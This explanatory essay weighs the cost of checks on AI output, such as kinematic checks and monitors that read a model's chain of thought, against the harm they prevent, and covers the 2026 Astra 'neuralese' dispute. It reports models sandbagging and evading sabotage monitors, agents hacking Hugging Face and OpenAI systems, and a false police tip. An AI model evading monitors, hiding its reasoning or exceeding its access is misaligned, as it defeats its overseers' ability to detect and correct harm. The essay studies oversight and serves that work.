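An exact check may test the wrong property. Fishman and colleagues gave a classical planner a map built from a single camera view. The map treated space as empty unless the camera had seen something there. The planner's paths avoided every obstacle on the map, but in 16.4% of the problems they hit something in the simulated scene. MπNets, which had no exact check, collided in 3.1% of the problems from a single view. A path-smoothing program in the same project checked for collisions only at separate points and sometimes missed a collision between them.

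A fallback may also be too slow. In the earlier example, an answer took 160 ms on average, but 2,060 ms when the first attempt failed, slightly longer than searching from the start. A robot that has to react within half a second can't wait that long, so it needs a trusted action it can take immediately, such as stopping.

Failures can also come all at once. Suppose a warehouse server receives ten planning problems per second and 5% need a two-second search. The searches keep one processor busy on average. If someone rearranges the shelves and the failure rate rises to 60%, the searches need twelve processors. A server with four, which had plenty of spare capacity the day before, would fall steadily further behind.

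A check that rarely catches a bad answer may still be needed, because the low failure rate applies only to the problems the system has met so far. Even for those problems, 1,000 independent uses without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, since at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. If the check takes 10 ms and catches one bad answer in 10,000, it uses 100 seconds of computing for each failure it catches, and someone may propose removing it. That would also remove the count of failed answers, so nobody would see the rate rise after the shelves move.

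## When a checkable computation is worth its cost

Whether a check is worth keeping depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it costs. Suppose a fraction p of a system's answers are wrong, the check catches a share c of those errors, and an error that gets through does harm H on average. The check then prevents an expected harm of p × c × H per answer, so it is worth keeping if

p × c × H > K

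where K is everything the check costs per answer. That includes computing, delay and the time people spend on false alarms. It also includes lost capability, if the system has to work less well so that there is something to check. The rule covers a written trace too, with c as the share of errors that someone catches only because the trace exists. If a system already has other checks, c counts only the errors that those checks miss.

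### A robot arm

Suppose a robot arm picks up parts in an area closed to people. A network supplies the joint angles, and one answer in 1,000 would make the arm miss and break a part worth $2. Checking the angles with forward kinematics catches 99% of these errors and misses the 1% caused by small differences between the real arm and its specification. Delay costs the warehouse $60 an hour, or 1.7 cents per second.

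The forward check prevents 0.001 × 0.99 × $2 = $0.00198 of harm per answer, about a fifth of a cent. If the check takes 0.1 ms, the delay costs less than 0.0002 cents, so the check is worth over 1,000 times its cost.

The warehouse should keep the forward kinematics check but not replace the network with a complete search. Votroubek and Kroupa's global solver took 0.26 seconds on average for one seven-joint arm, which here would cost 0.43 cents per answer. That is twice the harm from all the network's errors combined, and the check already catches nearly all of those errors.

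If people work near the arm, the average harm per error might be $1,000. The errors that forward kinematics misses then cost 0.001 × 0.01 × $1,000, or one cent per answer, which is more than the search costs. But the search still wouldn't help, because it relies on the same specification and would make the same errors. A camera that measures the hand's actual position could catch them.

### An agent that changes critical software

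Now suppose an AI agent makes changes to a bank's payment software. One change in 2,000 contains a serious flaw, which does $1 million of harm on average if it goes live. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions catches 60% of these flaws. A monitor that also reads its reasoning catches 80%, so the readable reasoning is responsible for 20 percentage points. It prevents

(1/2,000) × 0.20 × $1,000,000 = $100

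of harm per change. The costs per change might be:

| Cost of keeping the reasoning readable | Assumption | Per change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | More text to write and to monitor | $4.00 |
| Delay | 10 minutes at $60 an hour | $10.00 |
| Lost capability | The agent fails on 3% more changes, and an engineer does each for $150 | $4.50 |
| False alarms | An engineer reviews 2% of changes for $150 each | $3.00 |
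| Total | | $21.50 |

The readable reasoning is worth nearly five times its cost, and it would still cover its cost if serious flaws were as rare as one in 9,300 changes. If the same agent edited the text of a website, where a flaw does $1,000 of harm, the reasoning would still cost $21.50 but its benefit would be 10 cents.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. A developer could therefore require readable reasoning only when the access or stakes are high. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost".

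The 20-point estimate of the extra share that readable reasoning catches is the most doubtful figure. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's chain of thought can detect reward hacking far better than watching its actions and outputs alone, but that result concerns o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The 25 experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether watching actions and blocking suspicious ones will be enough to prevent harm. If it is, the extra share is close to zero.

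### Where the simple rule misleads

The 20-point gain also depends on the two monitors making independent mistakes. Suppose the action monitor misses 40% of flaws and a monitor that reads only the reasoning misses 50%. With independent mistakes, both miss a flaw 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, which gives the 80% in the example. If the reasoning monitor catches only flaws that the action monitor also catches, it adds nothing. That could happen if both monitors run on the same language model and miss the same kinds of flaws. Correlation between the flaws also affects how much damage they do. Five independent flaws in a year may each hit one service, while one misconception repeated in five changes could disable a service and its backups together.

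Rare inputs make the error rate hard to estimate. If the agent makes 10,000 changes in a year and none causes serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the readable reasoning would prevent an average of $60 of harm per change, so one year without serious harm is not enough evidence to remove it. The bank would need about 28,000 changes without serious harm to bring the highest plausible rate below the break-even point, and that evidence would apply only to the kinds of changes it had already seen.

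Deliberate deception lowers c where the harm is greatest. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, so it expects evasion to be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. If half of the expected harm at the bank came from sabotage that the agent could plan without revealing it in its written reasoning, the value of reading that reasoning would fall from $100 to $50 per change. The monitor would still pay for itself by catching honest mistakes, but the bank would be wrong to treat a clean record as evidence against sabotage.

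However, the rule counts only the errors that a monitor blocks, and one discovery can also reveal a lot about a model. If an agent's reasoning exposes 20% of its attempts at sabotage, and the attempts are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of 20 is 99%. The developer can then withdraw the model before it tries again. But an agent that has learned to conceal such plans would probably conceal all 20, in which case the attempts would not be independent.

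Irreversible harm is hard to put into the formula. If the bank can undo a bad change within minutes, it can let the change go live and check it afterwards, but if the change destroys account records and their backups, only a check made beforehand helps. Suppose one serious flaw in 1,000 does this, at a cost of $10 billion. This adds $10 million to the average harm per flaw, ten times the original figure, so the decision depends mainly on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

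The bank could instead set a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an irreversible loss. With 10,000 changes a year, it should expect five serious flaws, which create a 0.5% chance of such a loss without monitoring. Watching the agent's actions reduces that to 0.2%, and reading its reasoning as well reduces it to 0.1%, which is still ten times the limit. The readable reasoning is worth its cost, but to meet the limit the bank would have to stop the agent from touching the backups.

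### Supervising the process or the outcome

A developer can train an AI system by judging its results or by judging the steps that lead to them. In their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, the founders of the research organisation Ought, argued that developers should build systems from steps people can understand and should supervise each step directly.

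One reason Stuhlmüller and Byun give for checking an AI system's steps is that outcomes often come too late to learn from. If a system recommends a pension reform, nobody will know for decades whether the advice was good, but people can check now whether it used the right population figures, considered the main alternatives and did the arithmetic correctly. Another reason is that a system trained on outcomes learns to produce whatever scores well, which may not be what its developers wanted. They also worry that an industry that has built its methods around outcomes may find it hard to change course.

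The main objection is that having humans judge the steps limits what the system can learn. A chess program limited to moves a human teacher could justify would miss many of the best ones. Training on outcomes also needs far less human labour wherever a computer can score the result, as in mathematics and programming.

Supervising a language model's steps also risks teaching it to hide its cheating, as in the experiments that put pressure on the reasoning text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this risk but add that such training might make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They leave open which effect matters more.

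OpenAI trains its reasoning models on outcomes and tries not to grade the reasoning text. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains that if training never grades the chain of thought, it doesn't directly reward a model for hiding bad intentions there. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users mainly because showing it would have put the company under pressure to make it look presentable.

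Two groups that want to keep the intermediate steps give opposite advice about grading them. The right advice depends on what the steps do. If a program carries out each step, as Lean does with a tactic, a better step gives a better result and grading it is safe. If the steps are mainly evidence about a network's hidden computation, grading them can make them less reliable as evidence.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

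In a position paper, Korbak, Balesni and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations give two reasons to expect useful evidence in a chain of thought. A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve the task, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. The evidence is more dependable when the model needs to write, because a tendency can disappear with further training or when the model detects monitoring.

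Schulz (2025) turns this into a two-part safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, then that monitors can detect any that the chain of thought adds. The first part gets weaker as silent reasoning improves, as it has with Astra.

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results with each model and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But they don't ask developers to preserve readable reasoning in all circumstances. If supervising the steps made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, the developer might accept the loss.

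They also point out that a monitor's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy. A monitor with many false alarms can be useful if a flagged model can easily try again. An accurate monitor may fail against a model trying to evade it, so they suggest testing monitors with a team that plays the adversary.

Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take a stricter position in *Suspicious Minds*, writing that progress in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Their argument is based on accountability and begins with incidents from that year. In July, OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of OpenAI itself. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department.

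The formula p × c × H leaves out the benefit of accountability. Even if nobody reads a readable record in time to stop the harm, investigators can use it to find out whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or knowingly ignored them. The two cases call for different repairs, and different people may be responsible. A requirement that capability must never reduce scrutability differs from the rule because it does not let developers trade one for the other. Applied strictly, it would rule out many ordinary improvements, because better pretraining alone seems to increase silent reasoning.

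### The safety argument for amortized systems

All of these arguments depend on the slower, checkable process being at least as safe as its replacement. Millidge disputes this where the slower process is an open-ended search. In the version of the essay written at Conjecture, he points out that a planner with enough computing power can find actions unlike anything it has done before. More computing power also makes it more likely to find any loophole in its objective. An amortized system given more computing power instead gets better at modelling its training data, which should make it safer if those data contain little unsafe behaviour.

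Millidge also expects amortized systems to improve gradually, with diminishing returns, and therefore to surprise people less. In the decision rule, replacing a search with a network could lower c, because the trace disappears, and also lower p × H, because the network is less likely to do something extreme. The replacement is worthwhile if the second effect is larger.

One reply, which Millidge raises himself, is that a network may learn to search internally. The best way to predict the answer to some problems is to solve them, so training could produce a direct optimizer inside what looks like an amortized system. He thought this would be difficult for networks with a fixed-length forward pass and no recurrence, but said his assessment might change as architectures did. Researchers later found planning in a Sokoban network, which shows that training can produce something close to a search,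 though that network was recurrent. A looped transformer would also remove part of the obstacle he described.

Readers of the essay raised other objections. One said that developers with more computing power would also use it to generate more training data. If they use a search to produce that data, any harmful solutions it finds become training examples for the network, and removing them could be as hard as constraining the search. Another noted that people can't infer how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs from its predictable improvement on familiar data.

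How well Millidge's argument holds seems to depend on where the training data come from. It is strongest for a network that imitates examples people have inspected. It is much weaker for a model trained by reinforcement learning to get a high score, because that training explores new behaviour and keeps whatever raises the score, including ways to cheat. Such a model can stay close to its training and still be unsafe. Even when there is good reason to expect a system to behave normally, that expectation doesn't help anyone detect abnormal behaviour.

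### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is an attempt to get the speed of an amortized model and the oversight of a slow process together. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described it with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018. It works in rounds:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers. This slow team is the amplified system.
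3. Distillation produces a new model that gives the team's answer in one go.
4. The new model replaces the old one in the team, which can now take on harder questions.

For example, the person might decide whether a large program is safe to install by asking a model about each of its modules. A later model answers questions about whole modules directly, so the person can ask about entire programs. AlphaZero learned chess similarly, by training its network to predict the results of a search that used the network.

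Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five simple algorithmic problems, using a program in place of the person. The models learned to solve them without seeing correct answers to the hard questions, and only somewhat more slowly than models trained on those answers. This supports the claim that the method can transfer skill, but the safety case also requires the new model to keep whatever made the overseen team trustworthy.

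Small losses of accuracy in distillation can add up. Suppose each hard question depends on three easier answers, and distillation adds an error in 0.1% of cases. If any of those answers is wrong, the final answer will be wrong too unless the person corrects the error.

| Round | Error rate if nobody checks the easier answers | Error rate if checks catch 90% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
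| 2 | 0.40% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.14% |

When errors are rare, each round multiplies the previous error rate by about k(1 − c), where k is the number of easier answers and c is the share of wrong answers that the checks catch. Errors stay small if this product is below 1, so with three easier answers the checks have to catch more than two thirds of the wrong ones. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, and a person who sees three consistent answers may not look further.

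Distillation also preserves only what its training measures. For example, the internal steps of Deng and colleagues' networks stopped being readable once training scored only the final answers. A new model could likewise match the overseen team on every training question, but for a different reason. The difference would show only on a question where the two reasons lead to different answers.

Christiano's proposed remedies include searching for inputs on which the distilled model misbehaves and giving the overseers access to its internal states. Both are ways of checking the model again after distillation, so overseers can't skip that check by assuming that distillation preserves what people oversaw. The method remains attractive because each round's overseers have a stronger team to help them check.

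### The dispute over Astra

The question of how much readable reasoning to give up became public in September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, its report on recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that recurrent depth reduces the computing needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of leading models.

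Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, said it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that investigators had relied heavily on written reasoning to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

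Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other developers adopted the technique and took it further, models might eventually do all their reasoning where people can't see it.

OpenAI replied that it had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, and pointed to Pachocki's estimate of Astra's computational depth. The reply answered the claim that Astra reasons entirely in hidden states, and some critics softened their position, but it did not show that monitoring worked as well as before. Two days after the report, OpenAI announced that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It said Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

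In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the monitor had detected 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would have received half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. A drop in detection that large is unlikely for monitors that see actions as well as reasoning, but the flags alone can't rule out a smaller drop.

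Pachocki attributes the decline in monitorability to better pretraining, to models' greater control over their written reasoning, and to models increasingly mixing that reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, even if they leave the reasoning itself unsupervised. If he is right, avoiding recurrent depth would not be enough to keep models monitorable.

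He proposes training monitors with direct access to the network, so that they can read both the text and the model's internal states. Such monitors could work on reasoning a model never writes down, and they would not slow the model down by making it write more. But like the probes for latent reasoning, they would depend on labelled examples. UK AISI concluded that the newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the expected loss of the current ones. In December, Taylor and colleagues added that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

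Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that chain-of-thought monitoring was always too fragile to coordinate an industry around. Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, answered that eventual failure is no reason to give up a useful tool before anything can replace it. Shavit's argument seems stronger as long as monitoring still catches misbehaviour that other tools miss, but Achiam's warning applies to any safety case that rests on monitoring alone.

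### Who pays for the check

The decision rule counts all harm and costs, whoever bears them, but a developer may count only its own. In the software example, readable reasoning prevents $100 of harm per change and costs $21.50. If the bank and its customers bear 90% of the harm, the developer gains only $10 from preventing it and would save money by dropping the readable reasoning, although the net loss to everyone combined would be $78.50 per change. The bank could pay for the monitoring, but other victims may have no contract through which to arrange this. Hugging Face, for example, was not a party to any contract about the agents that attacked it.

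Competition makes this worse, because a developer that keeps a slower, more readable model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the loss may grow as the hidden methods improve. Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. In *An Alien Mind* he calls for mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. If all developers had to meet the same standards, careful ones would not be at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has said that it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said where the limit is.

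Developers that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The report must describe the model's architecture in general terms and how it differs from the developer's other models. It must also cover changes that affect how well safety measures work, and the code's example is a chain of thought that people find less legible.

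The AI Office must normally have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but only if it first sends an interim report that includes the information about changes such as reduced legibility. Developers must also state in the report the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold, and update it if one of them occurs. A developer whose justification depends on reading the chain of thought would have good reason to list a loss of monitorability among those conditions.

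Constantin points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that recommended developers report monitorability, and that the EU's code turned this recommendation into a filing. The filing goes to a regulator, whereas the paper proposed that developers publish their results. The code's wording can also be read in more than one way. Astra's written reasoning may be perfectly legible and still contain less of what a monitor needs, so a developer that reported only on legibility could miss the more important change.

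The code does not set a minimum level of monitorability or tell developers which architectures to avoid. Developers can also decline to sign it and show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules for these models, by demanding information or recalling a model, on 2 August 2026, about a month before OpenAI released Astra.
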